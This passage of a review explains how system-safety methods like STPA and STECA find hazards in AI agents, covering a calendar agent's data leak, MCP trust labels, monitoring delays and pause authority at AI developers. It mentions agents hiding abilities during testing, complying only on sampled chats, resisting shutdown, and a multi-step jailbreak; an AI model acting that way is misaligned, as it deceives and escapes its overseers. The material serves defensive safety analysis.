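| Allowlist | Permits a flow without asking | The first notice to each attendee after an update |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Whether an email should include private information |

Software outside the agent would intercept every tool call and apply these rules before the call runs. A second model could screen the emails instead, but Doshi and colleagues object that it might miss what an appointment's title implies or block harmless messages. A persistent attacker may also need to get past that model only once.

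The mustlist is the unusual part of this design because most enforcement work tries to stop bad actions. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that stopping them does not ensure that the agent completes its task safely. If a blocklist stops the email to Bob and nothing else happens, his colleague avoids a loss of privacy, but Bob suffers the other loss because he turns up at noon for a meeting that has moved.

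Read literally, the order rule requires the agent to announce a new time even if the calendar service rejects it, because the rule applies to each *call* to the update tool, whether or not the update succeeds. A full analysis would probably have found this flaw, since STPA's last step covers cases where a controller issues a correct command and the system fails to carry it out.

The data-flow rule is also stricter than it first appears. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the usual calculation, in which a result may go only to people who could read all of its sources. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people allowed to read *x*, then

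R(result) = R(source 1) ∩ R(source 2)

In the calendar example, only the user may read the appointment, while the user and Bob may both read the meeting. The intersection of these two sets of readers contains only the user, so an agent that has read both events cannot email Bob without approval. This applies even to a message that says "moved to 3 p.m.", because the agent chose the new time using the appointment.

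Doshi and colleagues mention the option of masking the appointment, so that the agent sees only that noon is taken. The system could then treat that fact as safe to share. It could also ask the user each time, but the researchers warn that frequent prompts lead people to approve without reading. How well the scheme works in practice will depend on how often it has to prompt the user.

### What labels would add to the Model Context Protocol

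Software that enforces a data-flow rule must be able to identify which data is private and which tools can send it elsewhere. MCP provides little of this information. According to the project's blog, a server can attach four optional hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with outside parties. Clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server.

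These hints also describe tools, but the calendar leak depends on the data, since the same tool can return a lunch or a medical appointment. Doshi and colleagues propose that servers supply at least three required labels. A capability label shows what a tool can do, such as write to an outside party. A confidentiality label marks information as sensitive or not, and a trust label separates verified outputs from unverified ones. Software can use the first two to block private data from reaching an email tool. The trust label would help in the GitHub attack, since text from a public request could be marked as untrusted before it influences anything. Labels can also mark uncertainty, so an event title tagged "unsure" for personal information could trigger a question to the user.

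A server can supply false labels. The MCP blog notes that a server labelled read-only could still delete files. Doshi and colleagues accept that labels are probably reliable only for an organisation's own tools, and suggest certification or a list of trusted vendors for other tools.

Labels applied in good faith can be debatable too. GitHub's own MCP server now labels its results, and Microsoft describes files and issues (discussion threads) from private projects as "trusted". According to the labelling code's documentation on pkg.go.dev, the files are trusted, but issues are untrusted even in private projects because an attacker could control their text. Trusting issues could let a malicious insider's request steer an agent, while distrusting them will presumably lead to more interruptions.

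### What has been built so far

Doshi and colleagues tested their idea on a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. Alloy's analyser checks every sequence of steps up to a set length for one that breaks a rule. Without the policies, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With them, it found none, and it confirmed that the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the attendees. The result holds for sequences within that length and assumes that the labels are right. The test did not use a language model or software that intercepted real calls. The team left building the policy engine and measuring how often users would have to confirm something for future work.

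Other groups have built parts of such a system. Microsoft has prototypes in which the client keeps a running label for everything the agent has read, and a policy engine checks that label before each tool call. One prototype is an experimental feature of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, and does not yet cover all tools. Microsoft's description gives no figures for attacks stopped or tasks completed. The labelling code for GitHub's server was public by May 2026, according to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) page, but it only defines the labels, and a separate service has to enforce them.

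The standard has changed less. Five proposals for new annotations were open in March 2026, and the Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, with entries up to October, contains no trust or sensitivity labels. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes a July release that made the protocol stateless. Each request is now handled independently, so software that enforces rules about sequences of requests has to keep the history itself.

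Schneider and colleagues wrote 16 security policies for a catalogue of 32 tools and checked which combinations their rules would allow. The strict mode requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data in the chain. It blocked 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of triples, so an operator who adopted it would have to do without most three-tool workflows. A looser mode, which mainly stops sensitive data from leaving the organisation, blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These figures measure how restrictive the rules are, not how many of the blocked combinations would have caused harm.

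*ActPlane* (2026) measured enforcement with a model in the loop. The agent writes safety rules before a task, and the operating system enforces them. On a benchmark of 361 personal-assistant tasks, this prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviours that occurred without it. The result supports enforcement outside the agent, but it doesn't show that hazard analysis produces better rules, because the rules came from a model rather than from STPA.

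### Hazards in a tool that performs hazard analysis

Doshi and colleagues look at what an agent does to the outside world. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, by Samuel Tetteh and colleagues at Iowa State University, examines their own STPA tool, which mainly produces a document. From a short description of a system, the model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. For every control action, ordinary code then creates four empty slots, one for each type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why that type does not apply. Eight automatic checks look for faults such as vague wording or missing confidence levels. Several models can analyse the same system, and a voting component compares their results.

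Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to this kind of tool and treated the model as one of five controllers, alongside the checks, the voting component, the gate that releases reports and the engineer on call. Four of the hazards they identified concern records and release.

| Hazard | Safety constraint | How the code applies it |
|---|---|---|
| A model call leaves no log entry | Record every call, with the step, the model and a reference to what went in and came out | Each call adds a line to a log |
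| Two outputs come from different model versions and nobody notices | Record the exact model and version used for each step | The record of each run names the model |
| The governing rules change between runs | Record which rules governed each run | The record includes a hash of the rules |
| A report goes out while validation errors remain | Release nothing as final until the checks have run and their results are on record | The gate holds back the PDF and the email |

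The governing rules, which the paper calls a constitution, are a list of principles in the model's prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a text. In practice, it changes whenever the text does.

An unlogged call leads to a loss only indirectly. If a braking system's analysis omits a hazard, engineers without a log of the call cannot tell whether the model never proposed the hazard, a check removed it, or the call failed. They may then fix the wrong part and omit the hazard again in the next analysis.

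Logs and hashes make a problem traceable but do not prevent it. Only the release gate can do that, and people can bypass it in two ways. An engineer can override the gate by writing a justification, which the tool records. The tool also always saves the analysis as a plain text file so that engineers can repair it, and anyone could email that file. The models run on outside services, which can change the weights or routing without notice, and the model name in the version record would not reveal a change made under the same name.

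At least one of the paper's other hazards had already happened. The voting component originally compared items by their identifiers, so when two models used different names for the same controller, it reported 100% disagreement. This is an interface fault, since the comparison could be wrong even if both analyses were sound. The replacement compares the words in each item but still misses many paraphrases. It matched 22% of unsafe control actions across models, while a method that compares meanings matched 75%.

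### What the experiments measured

The main experiment tested whether a model running the tool on its own description would produce the eight principles the researchers had derived for the surrounding software. A scanner looked for keywords associated with each principle. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together produced all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini produced three. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that a capable model can recover the principles from the tool's design.

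The set-up does not support that conclusion well, because the prompt already contained the eight principles, and several of them specify which unsafe control action to raise. A second test, on a code-review assistant whose description mentions neither audit logging nor the recording of model versions, also found all eight, but it used the same prompt. Runs with no principles in the prompt are a better test. Over three such runs, the weaker pair raised an average of 4.7 of the eight, more than the 3.0 it raised with the full list. This is reasonable evidence that the hazards follow from the design, though the description names some of the relevant components. The paper reports no such run for the stronger pair.

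For comparison, the researchers ran the tool on an automatic brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. With the full list, the two weaker models scored zero on all three. The researchers take this as a sign that the eight principles are specific to AI tools, but Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.7 on the infusion pump. Pumps also keep logs and run versioned software, so the principles are probably not entirely specific to AI tools.

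The choice of model also greatly affected the analysis. Given the same description of the tool, GPT-4o listed 48 unsafe control actions and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 248. The length of the list is a poor measure of its quality. Claude Opus 4.8 filled all 156 of its slots and never judged a type of unsafe action inapplicable, which suggests that it may have been completing every slot without considering whether each type applied.

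A separate experiment tested what the model writes when a request invites unsafe work, such as inventing a safety standard. It used 20 such requests and scored 300 responses from 0 to 2. The mean score was 1.03 with no principles and 1.85 with 21 principles about how to conduct an analysis. The share of fully safe responses rose from 10% to 80%. Adding the eight principles about the surrounding software produced no significant change. This is expected, because single requests do not exercise a log or a release gate. None of the experiments disabled the log, swapped the model version or altered the rules midway to see whether the safeguards would reveal the change. The automated tests confirm that each principle points to a real piece of code, but they do not show that the code works.

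### Whether a better model or an end-to-end test would help

The claim that these hazards come from the assembly holds for the record-keeping ones, which would remain even with a perfect model. A perfect model would make reports with unresolved errors rarer, so that hazard depends on both the model and the gate. In the calendar agent, a perfect model would keep the appointment out of the email, but the dial-in link would still be erased, because the model saw the old details and had no sign that they had changed.

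The leak to Bob, the best-known example in either paper, fits the claim least well. A tester could check for it by giving the bare model the three tools and a calendar with a private appointment, then reading what the model writes to Bob. Model evaluations can therefore cover the leak, even if nobody runs that test. They cannot detect the erased link or the record-keeping hazards, because the model's output is the same whether or not those occur. Neither paper describes harm that followed a passed test.

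Testing each step separately can still mislead. In one attack method cited by Schneider and colleagues, each prompt scored below 2% for harmfulness on its own, but the full sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time across eight models.

An end-to-end test runs the whole agent on a realistic task. It could catch more, depending on what the tester sets up and inspects.

| Hazard | Would an end-to-end test catch it? |
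|---|---|
| An email reveals a private appointment | Yes, if the test calendar contains one and someone reads the email |
| The agent announces an update that failed | Only if the calendar rejects an update during the test |
| An update erases a colleague's edit | Only if someone edits the event between the agent's reading and writing it |
| A model call leaves no log entry | Only if the tester counts the calls another way, such as from the provider's bill |
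| The model version or the rules change between runs | Not in a single run; the tester must compare runs using separate records |
| A report goes out with errors | Yes, if the tester plants an error and watches the outgoing email |

Testers are more likely to find a rare hazard by choosing tasks that could trigger it than by running many ordinary ones. If a private appointment clashes with a meeting in one session out of 1,000, then 300 randomly chosen sessions have only about a 26% chance of including such a clash (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Testing every sequence of tool calls is also impractical, since an agent with 32 tools can make a series of five calls in over 33 million ways. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) names the variety of risks, attacks and tool environments as a major difficulty for testing. A hazard analysis can identify the clash in advance, so that the tester can put it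 in the first test calendar. *ChainFuzzer* shows that automated search can also find dangerous combinations without STPA, at least where the harm is a recognisable security flaw.

The record-keeping hazards also affect the tests. A passed test is evidence about a particular model, set of rules and configuration, and it loses much of its value if nobody can tell whether the live product still uses them. Tetteh and colleagues ran into a related problem. In an early run without fixed sampling settings, the full list of principles appeared to sharply increase how many of the eight the tool raised. The increase disappeared when they fixed the settings and ran it again.

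## Analyses of development, handover and operation

One team usually prepares an AI model's training data, another trains the model, and a third builds it into a product, which the operator's staff then run. Each team relies on what it knows about the others' work, so hazards can arise when one team hands over to the next.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues looked for such hazards in three systems that use very different models. When they first posted the paper in October 2024, they knew of only a handful of attempts to apply STPA to AI. The first system predicts infections with linear regression, which computes a weighted sum of measurements. The second sets insulin doses with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The third generates images from written descriptions with a transformer, the kind of network behind language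 models.

### Nine control structures

For each system, the researchers drew separate control structures for three stages of development and use.

| System and stage | Main controllers | One hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Infection warning: data preparation | Data collection team, hospital database manager, data processing team | The data contain clues that exist only because doctors already suspected an infection |
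| Infection warning: model development | Development team, advised by physicians | Nobody can interpret the model's output |
| Infection warning: clinical use | Physician or warning system, depending on hospital policy | The physician diagnoses the infection too late |
| Insulin: automatic dosing | Learning program, pump, glucose monitor | The device gives too large a dose |
| Insulin: program design | Developer, advised by a doctor | The program recommends too small a dose in simulation |
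| Insulin: patient care | Physician, caregiver, device | The physician cannot monitor the patient |
| Images: data preparation | Responsible AI team, product team, automatic filter | The training data contain harmful content |
| Images: integration | The same two teams, prompt filter, image model, image filter | The product generates an unsafe image |
| Images: use | Client, filmmaker, viewer, image product, finished video | The video spreads false and harmful information |

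A Dutch hospital is developing the infection warning to alert doctors to late-onset sepsis, a dangerous illness in premature babies, before they suspect it. Its data preparation contains a hazard that is easy to miss. If a doctor who suspects sepsis orders an extra blood test, and the training data record the order, the model can learn that the order predicts sepsis. It will then score well on past records, which contain the same clue, but in use it will give no warning until a doctor is already suspicious. This could become a "passed" case, but the hospital was running the system only in the background, without doctors using its output.

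The researchers diagrammed the clinical stage under two alarm policies. Under the first, physicians may ignore an alarm, so they are the highest controller and the alarm is feedback to them. Under the second, the hospital requires physicians to act on the alarm, so the warning system controls them. A false alarm is more likely to lead to unnecessary antibiotics under the second policy, even though the model and its test scores are the same under both.

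In the insulin case, most hazards in the dosing stage are technical faults that a device test could trigger, such as a bad glucose reading. A less obvious hazard spans two stages, because the developer trains the program on simulated patients, who may not represent everyone, and a physician later decides who receives the device. The researchers list the narrow simulation and the unsuitable prescription in separate analyses, and the developer does not appear in the diagram of patient care. They argue that links between the diagrams keep such connections visible, but an analyst would have to add the link in this case.

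### From a damaged reputation to an old filter setting

The image case comes from *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), an earlier study by largely the same group. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed eight people who worked on text-to-image models and held workshops with 15 artists, then analysed a typical product without assuming anything about how its image model worked.

The analysts used STPA alongside an older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA). An FMEA analyst lists how each step or component can fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the scores gives a priority ranking, which STPA does not provide. For a filter that should remove sensitive records from the training data, complete failure scored 10 × 4 × 2 = 80. Partial failure scored 9 × 7 × 5 = 315, because it is more likely and harder to notice.

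FMEA and STPA each produced 47 entries across the three stages, with some overlap. Both sets of entries included the risk that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, or words used mainly by one social group, so that artists from that group could not generate what they described. STPA also produced entries about dealings between teams. For example, the responsible AI team, which sets ethical and legal requirements, might deliver its filtering requirements too late for the product team to act on them. This difference arose partly because the researchers' FMEA of data preparation covered only the filtering steps. An FMEA that included "deliver the requirements" as a step could have identified the same problem.

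One chain from the integration stage runs from a loss to its possible causes.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | The company loses its reputation |
| Hazard | The product generates an unsafe image, such as one with adult content |
| Control action | The responsible AI team sets the threshold at which a filter blocks an image |
| Unsafe control action | The team does not update the threshold for this product, so an old one stays in force |
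| Loss scenario | The old threshold suited a different use, and the team lacks the time or knowledge to change it, or nobody clearly owns the setting |

Some made-up numbers show how much the threshold matters. If the model generates adult images for a share *p* of prompts, and the filter misses a share *m* of those images at threshold *t*, then users see one for this share of prompts:

E = p × m(t)

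Suppose the image model produces an adult image for 1% of prompts. If a strict filter threshold misses 5% of those images and the old, looser one misses 40%, users see 40 adult images per 10,000 prompts under the old threshold instead of 5. A test of the image model alone measures only the 1% rate, so it can't detect this hazard. A test of the assembled product would detect it if the tester used the live threshold.

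Feedback between the teams is also missing. The product team adjusts the image model but does not see what the image filter blocks. If an adjustment made the model produce many more unsafe images, only the responsible AI team would have the filter results that showed it.

The responsible AI team and the product team can each give the other information too late. The responsible AI team may have too many reviews to finish this one before launch. Or the product team may not explain who will use the product until late, so the responsible AI team has to use generic requirements. Either way, the product may launch with old filters.

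Rismani and colleagues' 2023 study was a proof of concept. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The interviews make the handover hazards plausible, but the product was hypothetical. The researchers note that companies usually keep such internal problems confidential. Outsiders therefore have little chance of finding out how common these hazards are.

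### What the PHASE guideline changes in STPA

Rismani and colleagues drew on their experience from the three cases to write a guideline for people without training in system safety, called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA but changes how analysts interpret them.

In the first step, analysts consider injury, damage, performance losses such as wasted time, and social harms such as discrimination. They draw the system's boundary around the work of developing or using a model, because developers can choose the data and the design but have little direct control over what the model learns from them.

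The second step allows a component to change roles, as the sepsis warning does when the hospital makes alarms binding. The third step needed the least change. The researchers found that unsafe control actions in AI systems tend to be malfunctions, poor design choices or misuse, and failures of coordination, and that whether an action is unsafe often depends on its social setting.

They extend the loss scenarios in the fourth step to include changes in what a system can do. Retraining, updates or wider use may leave the old safeguards inadequate. For instance, a prompt filter built for short English descriptions might miss unsafe requests once an update lets the model follow instructions in other languages.

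These changes are smaller than they may sound. STPA's definition of a loss is broad enough to include discrimination. The researchers describe scenarios about changing capabilities as unique to AI, but safety engineers have long known that a controller's beliefs about a process go out of date as the process changes. AI may make this happen faster. The guideline's main contribution is probably its instructions and examples, which give a machine-learning team a starting point. The researchers improved it using comments from students who tried it on a graduate course, but did not measure whether it helped anyone find more hazards. The guideline also stops before the step of writing safety requirements.

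Uptake seems to have been limited. The main later use of the 2023 study was by the same group, as the third PHASE case. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) states that practitioners seldom use proactive methods to anticipate hazards, and proposes that language models could help them. Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the four standard STPA stages to a research agent that might leak an AI company's code. Barrett and colleagues also build directly on the STPA handbook, and cite neither of the earlier studies.

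### One control loop in operation

Barrett and colleagues study what happens once a system is running. They define loss of control as a system no longer staying within its safety constraints, which covers both an AI that resists being shut down and an ordinary product whose staff have stopped checking it.

They analyse a single loop in which a human controller gives instructions, an actuator carries them out, and a sensor reports the result. The AI is part of the controlled process. An actuator might be the procedure for changing the AI's prompt or switching it off, and people can be part of the actuator or the sensor.

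For this loop, the researchers provide a table of prompts, which are possible causes for an analyst to consider in the third and fourth steps of STPA. Each row links a hazard and a control action to a cause and usually to a characteristic of AI, such as deception or the dependence it creates. A team responsible for one system starts with the hazard and works back to its causes. Policymakers can use a second arrangement of the table, which starts with the AI characteristic.

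In the worked example, a hypothetical intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. Staff check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with intelligence from other sources. The prompts below are rephrased as questions.

| Part of the loop | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's decisions | Do staff depend on the AI too much to restrict it? | Staff keep using the agent although it makes mistakes |
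| Controller's process model | Has something changed without staff noticing? | Suspects adopt new code words |
| Actuator | Could a correction come too late? | Testing and approval delay an update |
| Controlled process | Could the AI pursue goals that staff did not intend? | An agent trained to protect privacy does not flag chats that would identify people |
| Sensor | Could the AI distort the feedback? | The agent predicts which chats staff will sample and complies only on those |

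Corrections can also create hazards. In one scenario, the agent finds patterns that predict plots better than the words staff chose, and it stops flagging some chats that contain those words. Staff notice these unflagged chats in their samples and make the agent use the word list again, which makes it worse at finding plots. They might not be able to tell from the samples alone whether the agent had improved or was failing.

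Several prompts about model evaluations describe in advance how a "passed" case could arise. Staff may trust an AI because it passed tests that could not distinguish the intended goal from a similar one, or because it concealed an ability during testing. The test result then becomes part of the controller's process model, and a misleading one can contribute to an unsafe control action, such as deploying the AI with weak safeguards.

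The researchers report that their table was straightforward to apply and that many of its rows fitted the example. This is weak evidence because they wrote both the table and the example. They did not compare the framework with alternatives, and they describe the table as preliminary and incomplete.

### A loss when every part works properly

A loss can occur even when every part of this loop works properly, as with the ferry and the anti-theft devices. Barrett and colleagues make this point without working through an example, but their chat monitor can serve as one.

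Suppose that suspects change their code words every 14 days. As planned, staff review samples every 7 days and take 10 days to test and approve an update. They always spot new words at the first review. If the suspects adopt new words on day 0, staff notice by day 7 and the agent has the words by day 17, but the suspects stopped using them on day 14. The agent's list is always out of date, even though the agent finds every word on it, the reviewers make no mistakes and each update works.

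An evaluation of the agent would show that it reliably detects the words it has. Shortening the review interval to two days would put the new words in place by day 12, but would give the agency only two useful days in each cycle. Speeding up approval would be more effective, although it would leave less time to catch a faulty update.

The framework leaves out many common arrangements: several AI agents working together, an AI that shares control with a person, an AI that acts as the controller, and a system with no single controller. The researchers also exclude AI that modifies itself, malicious people, interactions with other systems, and every phase except operation. They consider managers and regulators only as sources of safety constraints.

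These limits would matter even if the chat monitor were slightly different. For example, if a second AI summarised the samples for the staff, control would be partly shared. Both AIs might overlook the same code word, and the single loop cannot represent that shared weakness.

Control can also weaken gradually. Drawing on Leveson's work, Barrett and colleagues warn that organisations become complacent when no accidents occur, and may even relax rules that seem unnecessary. They recommend regular audits and a formal review of changes, which can reveal weaknesses before a loss occurs.

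### Who has the information needed to act

PHASE covers development, handover and use, while the single loop covers only operation. In both, the person or team who could prevent a hazard often lacks the information needed to do so.

| Hazard | Who can act | What they need to know | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sepsis model learns from doctors' suspicions | Data processing team | Why doctors ordered each test | Doctors |
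| The image filter keeps an unsuitable threshold | Responsible AI team | Who will use the product and why | Product team |
| The image model has the wrong constraints | Product team | Which images the filter blocks | Responsible AI team |
| A patient receives an unsuitable insulin device | Physician | Which patients the simulation represented | Developer |
| The chat agent does not flag a plot, to protect privacy | Agency staff | That training gave privacy a high priority | Developer |
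| The chat agent misses new code words | Agency staff | Which unflagged chats discuss plots | Nobody, until another source reveals one |

A better handover could supply what is missing for the first four hazards. The product team could describe its users before the responsible AI team sets the threshold, and the company could block the launch until someone confirms the setting. The insulin developer could use the prescribing instructions to list the patient groups missing from its simulation. These measures don't require changing the model.

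The privacy hazard is harder to remove this way. A developer knows what it trained an agent to do, but may not know how the agent will weigh privacy against a bomb threat. The agency knows that this conflict will arise, but may be unaware of the training. Either could test the agent on chats that identify a suspect if somebody told them the conflict might arise. If neither did, the hazard would count as "untested".

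A handover can't reveal the new code words, because neither the developer nor the operator knows them at first. Random sampling helps little when plots are rare. Similarly, randomly chosen test sessions would seldom include the calendar agent's clash between a private appointment and a meeting. A developer who gets no feedback after release is in much the same position. The agency could plant test chats containing new code words, but it would first have to learn the words from an informant or another source outside the loop.

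## An analysis from public documents of a developer's internal coding agent

AI companies use their own models as internal coding agents, often before releasing them to customers. The company is then both developer and operator, so it could in principle know everything relevant about the model's training and use. But the agent can change the company's own code, which may include the programs that train and test later models.

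In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a June 2026 workshop paper, Aurelio Carlucci, Sean Fillingham, James Walpole and Jakub Kryś asked whether safety-engineering methods can find risks in this arrangement that model evaluations may miss. They used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to check a written plan for gaps, STPA to look for unsafe control actions, and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to examine how ordinary variation in people's and machines' work can combine to cause harm. A year earlier, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius had argued that developers cannot be highly confident in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) without systematically searching for hazards.

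Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes to a company's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. The words "in time" matter most for their results. A company that can stop an agent only after the damage is irreversible has lost control under this definition. An ordinary software bug counts only if it contributes to such a state.

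The analysis deliberately leaves out estimates of the probability of each step towards a disaster, which analysts make for some cyberattacks. There is no accepted list of steps for loss of control, there are no catastrophic cases to count, and there is no mature test of how often models try to misbehave.

### The developer and its safeguards

Carlucci and colleagues analyzed a hypothetical, generic developer. They based it on the published safety frameworks, risk reports and model documentation of leading AI companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on laws in California and the European Union. They assumed that the developer already had substantial safeguards and asked which hazards would remain.

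| Safeguard | What the analysts assumed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights and other sensitive resources | Hardware keys, limits on outgoing data, and approval by several people for the most sensitive access | Not designed to stop nation states or sophisticated insiders |
| Monitoring | An AI monitor reads agents' sessions, software filters and summarises what it flags, and a small team reads some of the results | People review only tens of cases a week |
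| Human review | Staff review code before it joins the shared codebase and approve commands that are not on a permitted list | The quality of review varies |
| Restricted execution | Some agents run in sandboxes, which limit the websites, tools and actions available to them | Does not cover everything |
| Reporting and response | Employees can report worrying behaviour, and a team investigates | The developer has not evaluated how well its investigations work |

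Because the system analyzed is a composite, a hazard that depends on one company's staffing and another's software might not exist at either. For example, the figure of tens of cases a week comes from Anthropic's documents, while OpenAI reported that its monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The analysts present the results as an illustration of the methods and make no claim about any particular company.

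Carlucci and colleagues listed six losses, such as damage to the company's reputation, and concentrated on two: losing intellectual property, and losing human control over the company's infrastructure or code. All six are losses to the developer. The analysis excludes harm to the public, although that is the main reason outsiders care about these systems. They accepted this limit because an analysis of both the company and society would have been too diffuse to produce usable requirements.

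### STECA: looking for gaps in a written plan

Before building a system, engineers often write a concept of operations, which describes who will run the system, what each person or machine may do, and what information each will receive. Fleming's thesis *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015) introduced a way to analyse such a document for hazards using STAMP. In *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development* (2015), Fleming writes that the aim is to find hazardous scenarios and undocumented assumptions while the design is still a concept.

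An analyst using STECA checks whether each control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether controllers coordinate. Suppose the online retailer's plan stated only that "the refund limit follows company policy". The analyst would record that nobody is assigned to enter the limit and that nobody receives feedback on it. The retailer could then fix both problems before anyone mistakenly entered 2 instead of 200.

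AI developers do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from their sources. They then turned it into a table. Each row lists a controller, its action, the process it acts on and the feedback it receives. When the sources did not identify one of these, they entered "absent" rather than guess. However, some practices are so universal in the industry that a source's failure to mention them is not evidence that they are missing. For these, they assumed the practice exists and asked who maintains it.

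The finished model has 21 rows and 15 controllers: five AI systems, four pieces of infrastructure and six human roles. It yielded about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The sources describe monitoring and enforcement in some detail, and most of the questions about those areas concern quantity, such as whether there are enough reviewers for the volume of code. The sources contain much less about who maintains the rules and who coordinates the people applying them.

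Four control actions have no named executor. The sources do not identify who in the company:

- maintains the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use
- assesses catastrophic risk from internal use and prepares the quarterly summaries that California law requires
- pauses, restricts or reroutes a model when confidence in it falls
- reports safety incidents to the regulator.

California's law makes the company responsible for the summaries and the reports, but an outsider cannot find out which person or team does the work. This could matter most for incidents that pose an imminent threat, which the company must report within 24 hours. If two teams each expect the other to file the report, the company could easily miss that deadline.

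The second group of gaps concerns the upkeep of rules. Four mechanisms limit what the agent can do: access controls, the list of permitted commands, automated tests that flag code changes for breaking security rules, and the sandbox. The sources describe all four but do not identify who writes the rules for each one. The access policy also appears in the first group, so the two groups contain seven separate gaps in total.

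A rule that nobody is assigned to maintain is hazardous because it can become outdated while the mechanism enforcing it still works perfectly. Suppose engineers add 30 commands to the permitted list over a year, each for a good reason. Reviewers check individual code changes, so none of them would ask whether the agent still needs all 30 commands or what it could do by combining them. The text-to-image product had a similar weakness when nobody clearly owned the filter threshold. Public documents can show that a rule has no named owner, but only incident reports can show actual configuration errors.

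### Who can pull a model back

The third STECA result is that an executive safety officer may authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but Carlucci and colleagues found no named counterpart with authority to scale back deployment.

Their own table supports a narrower claim. In another row, the same safety officer makes scaling decisions, which can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. So the sources identify someone who can set limits on deployment, but no controller who would act later, when a model already in use begins to cause concern. That gap is still serious, because a pause may be needed within minutes and a scaling decision probably takes much longer.

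OpenAI has since described how it paused internal access to a model and later restored it with a monitor that can pause individual sessions (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, July 2026). According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published a month later, the system pages the safety, security and research teams about the most serious alerts. If they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

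This largely fills the gap for one developer and one type of alert. It also makes pausing the default, so the teams don't have to prove that something is wrong before they act. But because three teams share the duty, each could wait for the others, which Carlucci and colleagues list among their loss scenarios as "diffusion of responsibility". OpenAI may have an internal rule for who decides.

Carlucci and colleagues apply the same caution to all their STECA results. An owner may exist without appearing in any public document. Some gaps are also to be expected because a safety framework is mainly a statement of commitments, not intended as an operating manual. The findings therefore show what outsiders cannot verify, which is weaker than showing that a safeguard is missing.

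The analysts planned a second pass that would compare the requirements with research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts, and classify each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. The paper explains this procedure but doesn't give the number of requirements in each category, and its main STECA results all come from the first pass.

### A stop command that arrives too late

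Carlucci and colleagues used a simpler control structure for STPA, with three controllers. A safety and security team can stop an agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. A software engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. The agent writes code and runs commands. The analysts identified 22 unsafe control actions and discuss one most fully, in which the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output.

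They traced this late command to four loss scenarios, which call for different remedies.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | Would a faster decision by the team help? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural delay | The team knows it should stop the agent, but the company's approval process takes too long | Yes |
| Missing or delayed feedback | A warning exists but waits in a queue or never arrives | No, because the team does not know there is a decision to make |
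| Too much feedback | The warning arrives among a mass of routine alerts | No, unless the team can pick it out sooner |
| Output that has already spread | Automated systems have used the harmful output before the agent stops | Only if the team acts before those systems do |

In the first two scenarios, the loss comes from the delays between the alert, the decision and the stop. No component has to break, as with the chat monitor whose word list was always out of date.

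Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research divide this time into three parts in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). If *t*₁ is the time from the agent's action to the alert, *t*₂ the time from the alert to human review, and *t*₃ the time from review to a remedy, the whole delay is

T = t₁ + t₂ + t₃

During a delay of *T* seconds, an agent that acts once every *s* seconds can take *T*/*s* further actions. With one action every 20 seconds, a 30-minute delay allows 1,800 / 20 = 90 actions. The 20-second interval is hypothetical, but 30 minutes is roughly the time to human review in the documents that Carlucci and colleagues used.

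However, those 30 minutes start only when an interaction ends, and the generic developer lets agents work alone for hours or even a day. If an agent does something harmful one hour into an eight-hour run, and the monitor reads the session only once it is over, the agent takes another 1,260 actions before the 30 minutes begin. By the time a person looks at the case, there may be no running session left to stop, and the team would have to repair the harm instead of preventing it.

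The number of actions is only a rough guide to the danger. Most of the 90 might be harmless edits that an engineer could undo, whereas deleting a single backup could be irreversible. Cutting the delay from 30 minutes to one would reduce the count from 90 to three but still not save the backup. The company needs to check irreversible actions before they take effect.

Later evidence suggests that stopping an agent can take longer than detecting a problem. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's account of an incident in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that. At one action every 20 seconds, the agent could have taken 54 actions before the review began and another 450 before the run stopped. The reason the last step took so long is not clear from these times.

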